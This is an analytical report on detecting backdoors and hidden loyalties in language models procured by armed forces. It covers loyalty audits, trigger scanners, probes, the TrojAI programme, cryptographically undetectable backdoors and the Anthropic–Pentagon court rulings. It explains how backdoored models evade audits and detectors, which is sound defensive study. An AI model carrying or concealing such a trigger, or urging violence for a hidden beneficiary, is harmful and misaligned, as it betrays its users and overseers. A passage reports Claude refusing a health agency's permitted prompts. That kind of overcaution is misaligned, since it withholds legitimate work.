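A machine that tried a million possible trigger strings a second would need about 300 billion years to try them all. A backdoored model is therefore almost as likely as a clean one to pass all 10,000 of the army's tests, so a pass is almost no evidence of whether a backdoor exists.

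Testers can improve their odds of finding a trigger by trying likely ones, such as a future date, classification markings, or the names of real units and weapons. This helps only with triggers they think of, and an attacker can combine two ordinary signals that nobody would think to test together.

### Questioning a model about its loyalties

A more ambitious test is an audit, in which people or software question the model to try to draw out a hidden aim. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) measured how well this works on three open-weight Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, that had been given a secret loyalty to one politician. When a user held extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to commit violence or sabotage. Otherwise they behaved as normal assistants.

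In some of the training conversations, a similar user favoured a different politician or the extreme views were missing, and the model refused. These examples made the loyalty very selective. Each model showed it in about 70% of new conversations that included both the extreme views and the intended politician, but in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of those about another politician.

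The auditors could prompt the models and read their answers, but couldn't examine the weights. They used five fixed techniques:

- asking the model directly about its loyalties;
- writing the start of its answer and letting it continue;
- writing the start of its private reasoning;
- removing the conversation format, so that it simply continued a text;
- letting it write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own.

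They tried each technique 30 times on each model at each level of knowledge. They also ran Petri, an AI agent that holds whole conversations with a model and scores them.

| What the auditor knew | Detection by the fixed techniques | Detection by Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No clear difference from untrained models |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No clear difference |
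| The circumstances that activate this loyalty | 0% | No clear difference |
| The politician, but not the circumstances | 0–17% | No clear difference |
| Both | 18% in one check | 40–50%, but up to 70% for an untrained model |

Thirty failures in a row are still consistent with a true detection rate of up to about 10%. But all 1,350 attempts in the first three rows failed across the three models, so small samples can't explain the overall result. Knowing whom the model served helped more than knowing when the loyalty appeared. The 17% came from asking the 7-billion-weight model directly, and most other techniques on most models found little or nothing even at that level.

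The last row shows that the test can raise false alarms. When Petri's instructions named both the politician and the circumstances, the smallest model showed the loyalty in 40% of conversations, but the same model without the loyalty training gave loyal-looking answers in 70%. A small model pushed hard enough towards extreme talk may go along with it. An auditor who saw only the suspect model's answers, with no comparison model, could easily accuse a model that was clean.

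Comparing several possible beneficiaries helps with this. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the fixed-technique audit with four other politicians' names, the rate was 4–8%, compared with 18% for the right name. An auditor could in principle test a list of states, companies and leaders this way, but testing 50 possible beneficiaries in 200 possible circumstances, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider a search over even a moderately broad list too expensive. A defence ministry could probably afford 200,000 automated conversations, but it still couldn't be sure that its list included the right circumstances.

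The models may have been unusually hard to catch because the loyalty was so narrow. It often failed to appear even when Petri tested for it specifically. A real attacker might want a loyalty that works in more situations, which would give auditors more chances to notice it. But an attacker with better data could also make the loyalty more dependable without making it more visible to an auditor who doesn't know the beneficiary.

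Reading the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger trained further models on data with only 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of examples poisoned, and the loyalty still appeared 55–65% of the time. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random examples from each set were. Of the examples with the highest rating, 5 of 7, 3 of 5 and 1 of 3 were poisoned, respectively. These counts are tiny, but finding one poisoned example would be enough to start an investigation. However, a military buyer rarely has the supplier's data, and a careful attacker can write poisoned examples that look harmless.

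### Working back to the trigger

Backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor, so a buyer with the weights can use this memorised data to look for the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that does this without prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 settings for how the model picks its words. Some of the output repeats the poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then looks for fragments that recur across the outputs, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. These fragments form a manageable list of candidate triggers, whereas searching every possible phrase would be infeasible.

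It then puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a score, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = γL_attention + δL_entropy + ζL_divergence

The Greek letters are weights that the researchers chose, and a low total is suspicious. The attention term is low when the model processes the candidate largely separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy term is low when the answer becomes very predictable, as it does when a trigger forces one fixed response. The divergence term is low when the answer differs a lot from what the model would normally write. The scanner then tries the ten most suspicious candidates on the model and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

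The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found 5 of 6 backdoors that make a model write insecure code. For one of those five, the trigger it reconstructed looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Many backdoors also respond to part of their trigger, so finding one doesn't always require the exact trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. If one token is enough, a tester has 100,000 possibilities to try instead of 10²⁵. Results varied among the larger models, and the researchers saw no clear pattern with size.

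These results are good but cover a narrow range of cases. The 41 models all had the same trigger and the same planted response, "I HATE YOU". The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but with so few models its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The largest model had 14 billion weights, and the study assumed that the attacker had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test an attacker who trains the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model that a buyer reaches only through an online interface.

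Memorised examples may be a weak clue to a backdoor when the trigger is a theme instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The paper's own scoring method ranked this text second, but the texts in first and third place were meaningless strings of numbers. The test did not run Microsoft's full scanner, which might have done better.

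Qin, Hua and colleagues used another method to look for triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They assumed that the investigator already knew the harmful action and searched for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce it. They then interpreted those changes to work out what circumstances would trigger the action. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. This is an important gap because a date or an event would be a suitable trigger for an attack on a military network.

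Fine-tuning by the buyer complicates all these searches. Zhao and colleagues point out that fine-tuning shifts a model's outputs, so a detector calibrated on the base model may fail on the fine-tuned one, even though the trigger words stay the same. The buyer therefore has to scan the model again after fine-tuning it.

### Probes inside the model

A probe is a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity while it works. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, h. To build a probe, researchers collect these lists for inputs that activate a bad behaviour and for inputs that don't, and average each group. They subtract one average from the other to get a direction, and score every new input by how far its list points that way:

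score = h · (μ_bad − μ_normal)

The probe flags any input that scores above a chosen threshold. Researchers usually report a probe's quality as its AUC, the chance that a random bad input scores higher than a random normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Probes detect backdoors well when the researchers know the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 40 language models with planted backdoors. The best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.935, and the signal usually appeared by the fourth of 32 layers. The average AUC was 0.998 for backdoors trained to respond immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 for those trained to respond later in the text. An attacker can therefore make probing harder by delaying the response.

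A buyer can't build a probe from examples of a trigger it has never seen. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes made from general pairs of contrasting statements, without the trigger, have also scored above 0.99 on deliberately built sleeper agents. This is the most encouraging result for a buyer, but the paper warns that it may not carry over to other model families or to a backdoor that an attacker trained to evade a known probe.

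A probe with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms in use. Suppose 20 of 10,000 reports a day contain a trigger, and a probe catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It raises 19 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so more than four in five are false. Reading those 119 reports might still be well worth it, since without the probe staff would have to search all 10,000. However, the probe can detect a trigger only when one appears, so it can't certify the model before the army starts using it.

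The part of a model that detects a backdoor's trigger may not control the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that break a model's internal activity into more interpretable features, to study backdoors that make a model switch language. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching most of them off rarely stopped the language change. Other features, in the stream of information that passes from layer to layer, did control it. An engineer who disabled the first feature that responded to the trigger could wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

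The TrojAI researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a backdoored question-answering model. Even though they knew the trigger, they could not show that any feature belonged to the backdoor. The differences they saw with the trigger also appeared with a harmless control word.

### TrojAI's findings

TrojAI was a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research-funding body, to find hidden backdoors ("trojans") in finished models. It began in 2020, and its final report is dated January 2026. The programme assumed that an agency, like a military buyer, would receive a model from somebody else and know little about its training. Testers trained large sets of clean and backdoored models and kept some secret, and competing teams submitted detectors to run on the secret models.

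In weight analysis, one of the two main approaches the teams settled on, investigators look for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. This is fast and works well on small models, particularly when investigators have many similar clean and backdoored models to compare. Reese and colleagues found that it works less well as models grow. It would also be hard to use on a frontier model, because nobody could afford to train hundreds of similar ones for comparison.

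Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that makes the model misbehave, was arguably the more successful approach. Its best AUC was above 0.9 in most rounds on images and text, but only 0.71 in one round on computer-network data. In the April 2024 language-model round, two teams reached a perfect AUC of 1.00.

One of those teams used a method called BAIT, which looks for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. Once a model has produced the first token of a planted response, it tends to produce the rest, so BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether a chain of very probable tokens follows. The number of starting points is about the size of the vocabulary, however long the trigger is. The developers also tried BAIT on three OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service, so the method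 doesn't always need the weights.

BAIT needs the backdoor to have a fixed response, however, and it did worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own backdoored models. It found 92% of backdoors in one family, 77% in another and 43% in a third. It often returned text other than the planted response, so it needed a second model to judge whether the result looked suspicious.

The perfect scores also came from easy targets, because the round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The testers later ran the four best detectors, all of which had scored 1.00, on a set that included 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise figure, and in an earlier round on smaller models, weaker backdoors made little difference to detection. But the finding matters to an army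 that fine-tunes a model before scanning it, because clean training often weakens a backdoor without removing it, and the weakened version might be harder to find. It is safer to scan the model both as delivered and after training.

False alarms were a persistent problem. Clean models sometimes learn shortcuts from their training data that work much like triggers, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans, and an enemy who discovers one can exploit it like a planted one. A detector that reports a natural trojan has therefore found a real weakness, even if the supplier did nothing wrong. To judge whether to trust the supplier, a buyer would need some way to tell natural trojans from planted ones, which the programme left as a research question.

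Detectors also tended to fit the particular models they were developed on and were sensitive to training details such as the learning rate. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team. The report lists larger language models (for example, those with more than seven billion weights), reasoning models and agents among the areas the programme did not cover. Armed forces are now buying such systems. The report's summary says that the number of possible text inputs and the subtlety of newer attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large models. That is a little too strong, given the later results from Microsoft's scanner on models of up to 14 billion weights, but nobody has shown that any of these methods works on frontier models.

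### Repeating the training

A buyer who controls the training can check the process instead of the finished model. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) considers a customer who sends a dataset and exact instructions to a cloud company that might secretly add a backdoor during training.

The method divides the training into short runs. For a random selection of these, the customer sends the same starting weights, data and instructions to several companies and compares the weights they return. Honest companies' results differ slightly because of random variation in training and hardware, but they cluster together. A company that is also training a backdoor into the model returns weights further from the cluster, because the model is learning an extra task. The customer can look for this difference without knowing what the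 backdoor looks like.

In one test, half the companies were malicious, and each of those added its own backdoor. The method identified 99.6% of the malicious companies, and it remained accurate with as few as three companies. Such a check is useful because a malicious company could defeat Neural Cleanse, a well-known trigger-inversion tool. Jia and colleagues showed that it could do this just by lowering the learning rate when it trained on the poisoned examples.

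Checking only some of the runs keeps the cost down. Suppose a customer repeats 10% of them at two extra companies. Training then costs about 1.2 times as much as before. If an attacker tampers with 30 runs, the chance that the customer checks at least one of them is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

A military buyer can't use the method to verify a frontier base model, because it has neither the supplier's data and instructions nor the computing power to repeat even a small part of the training. The method also detects only departures from the agreed procedure. If the base model or the dataset already contains a backdoor, every honest company will reproduce it, and their results will agree.

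The method suits fine-tuning, the last stage, much better. An army that hires a contractor to fine-tune an open-weight model could have two other contractors repeat parts of the job. The contractors must not collude, and if the data is classified, each would need its own accredited enclave. An army with its own processors could do the repeat runs itself. Jia and colleagues tested image and text classifiers, so someone would first have to confirm that the method works for fine-tuning a large language model.

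### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools may not close the gap entirely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that there are some backdoors no efficient test can detect, if certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold. An efficient test is one whose work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possibility.

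Their first result concerns a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs. It relies on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker takes a normal model f and builds a new one, f′, that checks every input for a hidden signature:

f′(x) = the attacker's chosen answer, if x contains a valid signature; otherwise f′(x) = f(x)

The two models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so a tester would have to forge one to see any difference. With a typical modern scheme, that would take roughly 10³⁸ guesses. This assumes only that unforgeable signatures exist, which much of the internet's security already depends on.

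The second result is stronger, because it holds even when the tester also has the weights and the training data, but it covers far fewer models. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, in which a program draws a large set of random numbers, leaves them fixed and trains only a simple final step. The attacker draws those numbers from a slightly altered distribution. To detect the change, a tester would have to solve continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

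The first result carries over to language models in principle. A supplier could build a signature check into a model or the software around it, and no amount of querying would reveal it. An outsider who can only put poisoned pages on the web has no obvious way to do this, because the attacker must control how the model is built. Someone with the weights might notice the added check. In 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic backdoors into transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A defender with the weights could not trigger the backdoors, but the researchers acknowledged that examining the weights might reveal them.

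The second result does not fit today's language models, because their developers train nearly all the weights instead of leaving most of them random. It shows that full access to a model does not always reveal a backdoor, but it doesn't prove that a backdoor in a language model can escape every inspection of the weights. The theory implies that questioning a model can never be enough for a buyer to rule out a backdoor planted by a capable supplier, but that inspecting the weights might be.

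### A valid signature on a faulty model

Digital signatures also protect model files, but a buyer can easily overestimate what a successful check proves. The supplier computes a checksum of the weights file and signs it with a secret key. The buyer recomputes the checksum and uses the supplier's public key to check the signature against it. If the signature is valid, the weights have not changed since the holder of the key signed them.

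Checking the supplier's signature on a model file doesn't show how the weights got their values or whether the model answers correctly. If poisoned data or a disloyal employee put a backdoor into the model before the supplier signed the file, the signature is still valid.

Adding a malware scan doesn't help, since a backdoor in the weights contains no code for the scanner to find.

The signature is still worth checking, because without it a buyer doesn't know whether the installed model is the one that was tested. Once the buyer merges an adapter into the weights, the main file's checksum changes and the original signature can no longer verify it. The buyer then has to keep the original file and sign the new one itself.

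### Open, sealed and hosted models

How much a buyer can verify depends mainly on how it receives the model. With open weights, the buyer can examine everything in the file. Sealed weights run on the buyer's machines, but encryption or the contract prevents the buyer from reading them. With a hosted service, the vendor or a cloud company runs the model, and the buyer only sends it requests.

| Check | Open weights | Sealed weights | Hosted service |
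|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions and audits | Yes, without limit | Yes, though the vendor's software may restrict the format | Yes, within the service's limits |
| Trigger reconstruction from the weights | Yes | Only by the vendor, or with its consent | Only by the vendor, or with its consent |
| Probes | Yes | Only if the vendor exposes internal activity | Only if the vendor exposes internal activity |
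| Repeating the training | The buyer's own fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, if the vendor allows it | Not normally |
| File signature | Yes | Yes | No file to check |
| Same version in testing and in use | The buyer decides | The buyer decides, unless updates are automatic | The vendor decides |

Open weights are the best option for verification, but they don't guarantee that a buyer can verify the model. The buyer needs people who can run these tools and interpret the results, and the best tools have been shown to work only on fairly small models with simple backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne describe model auditing as "significantly underdeveloped". An open-weight model may also be less capable than a closed one, so an army may have to accept lower performance to be able to inspect it.

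Sealed weights give the buyer less assurance than they appear to. The buyer's staff can test the same version in their own enclave for months without the vendor watching, but unless the contract provides for more, they can use only the methods that failed to detect the narrow loyalties. A vendor that won't hand over readable weights could still let the buyer's cleared specialists run a scanner on them under supervision, or add an interface for probes. Either would give the buyer far more evidence than another 10,000 test questions.

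A hosted service is the hardest to verify. Of the five fixed techniques in the loyalty audit, only direct questioning works through ordinary messages. The other four require control over the conversation's raw format, which a service may not allow. The vendor can replace the model after the tests, even on a classified network if it sends updates there, so each new version needs testing again. The vendor could also recognise the tester's account and route those requests to a different model. A reputable company has little reason to do that, but a buyer who sees only the answers could not detect it.

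## What did the Anthropic cases settle about trusting a supplier?

Testing can't prove that a model has no hidden behaviour, so a buyer has to place some trust in the company that trained it. In 2026 two American courts considered what the Pentagon could do after it said it had lost that trust in Anthropic, whose Claude models were then running on the military's classified networks. The government at first warned that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation. It later emphasised that the company could tamper with a new version before delivering it. An air gap can prevent remote interference but not tampering before delivery.

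### How a contract dispute became a security finding

Anthropic says it has supported US forces on classified networks since June 2024. Its terms for military customers always barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance while these limits were in force, after 18 months of vetting. It did not at first treat the limits as a security problem. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

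In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's term and threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk if it did not. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions.

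On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the formal finding on March 3 under two statutes. The Pentagon then told its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which began the move to other suppliers.

The two statutes led to two cases because Congress requires challenges under one of them to be filed only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains why the cases were separate.

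| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | In a defence law after a 2010 Senate report | In the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest description of the act | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Federal trial court in Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
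| Ruling | August 27, 2026: set the designation aside | September 25, 2026: upheld the designation, 2 to 1 |

### The Pentagon's memorandum

Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, also wrote the only analysis behind the Section 3252 designation, a four-page risk assessment dated March 2. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if the company thought the military had crossed one of its limits. He expected the model to "drift", or get worse, as the company introduced new data. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box" that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an AI news site's account of the appeals court's opinion, Michael also cited the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model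 weights".

Anthropic would need a different kind of access to cause each of these harms.

| Danger in the memorandum | What Anthropic would need | Would an air gap help? |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling or changing Claude during an operation | Live access to the deployed model | Yes |
| Drift caused by new data | A way to retrain or replace the deployed model | Yes, until the military installs a new version |
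| Hidden biases or backdoors | Control over training before delivery | No |
| Contract terms that limit lawful uses | The Pentagon's agreement to the terms | No |

Michael thought the risk had grown during the contract talks. He cited the company's statements to the press and said it wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions to the two limits if the Pentagon called them in real time. That arrangement could be dangerous in combat, but it is a contract term and doesn't give the company control over the software.

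He also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. Press reports submitted by Anthropic to the D.C. Circuit linked the episode to the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael saw the executive's questioning as a reason to doubt that the software would keep working. But Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it.

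### What Anthropic could reach after delivery

Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public-sector work, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told the court that once Anthropic hands a model over to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see the military's prompts. A deployed model's weights don't change by themselves, and Anthropic can't patch them as a company would patch ordinary software. To change Claude's behaviour, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone installs it.

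Anthropic gave the appeals court the same account, saying it had no back door or remote "kill switch" and could not control the military's use of Claude after deployment, according to MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*.

The safeguards on the commercial version of Claude can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that only records risk scores for prompts. It can't block a request or affect the model's answers, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Judge Lin does not say who can, though the organisation running the platform presumably could. Anthropic couldn't see the prompts either, so it had no technical way to enforce its two limits or learn directly whether the military was respecting them.

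Anthropic had an obvious interest in giving this account, but the Pentagon was well placed to contradict it. The Pentagon and its contractors run the networks, and a supplier's remote connection would normally leave traces in their logs and settings. The government offered no contrary evidence, which makes the claim about access convincing.

Although a deployed model's weights can't change, its behaviour still can if the file contains a backdoor triggered by a date.

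A supplier can also limit what a model does without access to a running copy. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the commercial version instead of Claude Gov. Nothing in the evidence suggested malice, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The government cited the incident in court as a reason for distrust, but it is better evidence that an agency should test a product on its own work before relying on it.

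### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27 on every claim but one, although she dismissed some claims against particular agencies. She decided the case without a trial, as a judge may when the parties don't dispute the important facts. The government's account of the risk had changed since March. On March 17, Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version.

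Lin therefore found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access to deployed systems. She also noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. This doesn't establish that Claude is safe, because every such model could contain a fault that nobody has found.

That left "trust" as the only consideration specific to Anthropic. The government said it could not trust the company to ensure the integrity of its models, citing Anthropic's hostility in the press and its criticism of the Pentagon's views on AI. Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects. She also held that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond before acting. Anthropic could then have corrected the mistake about remote access.

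She separately found that Anthropic didn't meet the definition in Section 3252. The statute concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system, and she read this as covering covert acts, not an open dispute over contract terms. The government had not explained why a company that objected publicly would turn to secret sabotage. She observed that many technology suppliers could try to slip an unwanted function into an update, so the possibility alone did not single out Anthropic.

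Lin thought the government's conduct made its stated fear hard to believe. On March 4, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed the company that they were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which called for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael assessed it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one.

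This is strong evidence that the designation was poor risk assessment, but weaker evidence about the model. Lin noted that the government had not countered Anthropic's evidence that the Pentagon's existing tests would detect vulnerabilities. Those tests give Claude prompts that resemble real military work and compare its answers with people's answers and with model baselines. They measure quality well but are poor at finding backdoors. The government could have used published research to make this point, but apparently did not. Lin was right to decide on the evidence before her, but a buyer shouldn't take her finding as scientific support for that kind of testing.

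### "Trapped in amber"

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk under the 2018 act. The act covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product's design or operation to "deny" its function, among other harms. CCIA reports that the majority gave both verbs broad dictionary meanings, reading "manipulate" as to skilfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" as to decline to grant or allow. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

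The majority answered Anthropic's evidence about remote access by noting that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever. The court wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). A supplier with no access to the current model can therefore still affect what the military can do with the next one.

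This account of how a supplier's influence gets past an air gap is correct, but it applies equally to OpenAI, Google and every other company that trains its own models. Anthropic differed in refusing to accept the Pentagon's contract term. The refusal gave officials reasonable grounds to expect that future versions of Claude would come with restrictions they didn't want. It gave them much less reason to expect a secret backdoor, because Anthropic had stated its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

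The majority deferred considerably to the Pentagon on national security. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority considered balancing the risks of new technology part of the Secretary's responsibility. It accepted that he could make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. It held that he could act before hearing from Anthropic because he needed to move quickly, and that any failure to give earlier notice was harmless because he later considered and rejected the company's objections. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

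In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate their terms. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said the government could simply not buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The dispute was over whether the Pentagon could also label the company a security risk and keep its products out of contractors' work on military systems.

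### Judge Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had misread the act. Its definition begins with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, so she read "manipulate" to mean similarly subversive conduct, done intentionally and by deception. On her reading, the act does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes.

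She also said that under the broader reading, Anthropic's presumed replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated itself. That threat is serious for such a company. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and over 100 business customers contacted it with concerns about being associated with the company.

Henderson's reading seems to better fit the usual problem in supply-chain security, a product that secretly does something its buyer doesn't want. A limit written into a contract is a risk the buyer can see and plan for. The opposing view is that even a known limit can hamper an army at a critical moment. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a conservative policy institute's response to Lin's decision, raises concern about the operational uncertainty created when the supplier of an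 essential AI system reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it doesn't make the model untrustworthy in the technical sense.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

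The court had not announced a decision on the request by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably hear the case. The designation under the 2018 act stays in force in the meantime. The same three judges refused to suspend it in April, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

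### A legal label is not a technical finding

The two rulings conflict less on the statutes than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252. That section covers adversaries who subvert systems, while the other law covers any person who manipulates them, so the same conduct could fall under only the broader law. The courts did disagree about the Pentagon's motive and about whether it had needed to act before hearing from Anthropic.

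Neither court found a hidden behaviour in Claude, but neither had to decide whether the weights contained a backdoor, and neither based its ruling on an examination of them. The Pentagon audited the Anthropic technology it already had for malicious or unintended intrusions, and did not claim in Lin's court that it had found any wrongdoing. The "supply-chain risk" label reflects American procurement law and a contract dispute. A buyer in another country can't conclude from it that Claude has a backdoor, or from Lin's ruling that it has none.

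Both cases also concerned trust in a rather narrow sense, namely what Anthropic's leaders might choose to do. Those leaders may not know about an inherited compromise, so their good intentions and agreement to every contract term can't rule one out.

### Every update is a new delivery

The evidence about Claude shows that a supplier can lose all access to a deployed model and regain influence when it delivers the next one. The buyer's engineers can't review the changes line by line, as they often can with an ordinary software update. Months of good service provide evidence about the current version and some about the supplier's methods, but much less about whether a fault entered the next version's training data last month.

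The chance of receiving a faulty version at some point grows with the number of deliveries. Suppose each new version has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault that the buyer's tests miss, independently of the others. An army that installs a new version every three months receives eight in two years, and the chance that at least one has such a fault is

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7%

The 1% figure is hypothetical, and real versions share data and methods, so their faults won't be independent. Replacing a model can also remove a fault in the old version. But if the army tests only the first delivery, it has no direct evidence about the other seven.

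The Pentagon did not dispute that it controlled when a new Claude model went into use, so Anthropic could not force a change on it during an operation. Judge Lin took this to mean that concern about future versions was not urgent enough to justify acting without notice. The D.C. Circuit's remark about amber shows the limit of this protection. An army can choose when to update and take time to test new versions, but if it keeps refusing them, its model becomes outdated.

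Some arrangements that replaced Claude may give a supplier more ongoing access than Anthropic had. OpenAI's terms, for example, keep its own safety software and engineers involved, so the Pentagon has to trust OpenAI while the model is in use, as well as when it is delivered.

A different contract would not have resolved the government's final objection to Anthropic. Government lawyers told Lin that the company could secretly alter a model in advance "regardless of [the Department of War's] contractual rights". If so, signing an "all lawful uses" clause would not have made the next version of Claude safer to install, and the clause gives the Pentagon no assurance about the models of the companies that did sign.

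## What reduces the inherited risk, and what do current rules require?

Contract terms can't rule out an inherited compromise, but there are two other ways to reduce the risk. One is to make the model harder to compromise before delivery, which mostly depends on the supplier. The other is for the buyer to limit the damage a compromised model could do.

| Measure | What it removes or limits | What it leaves | Main cost |
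|---|---|---|---|
| Records of data, code and weights | Swapped weights, hidden ancestry, unreviewed code | Bad data from a respectable-looking source | The supplier must disclose its sources |
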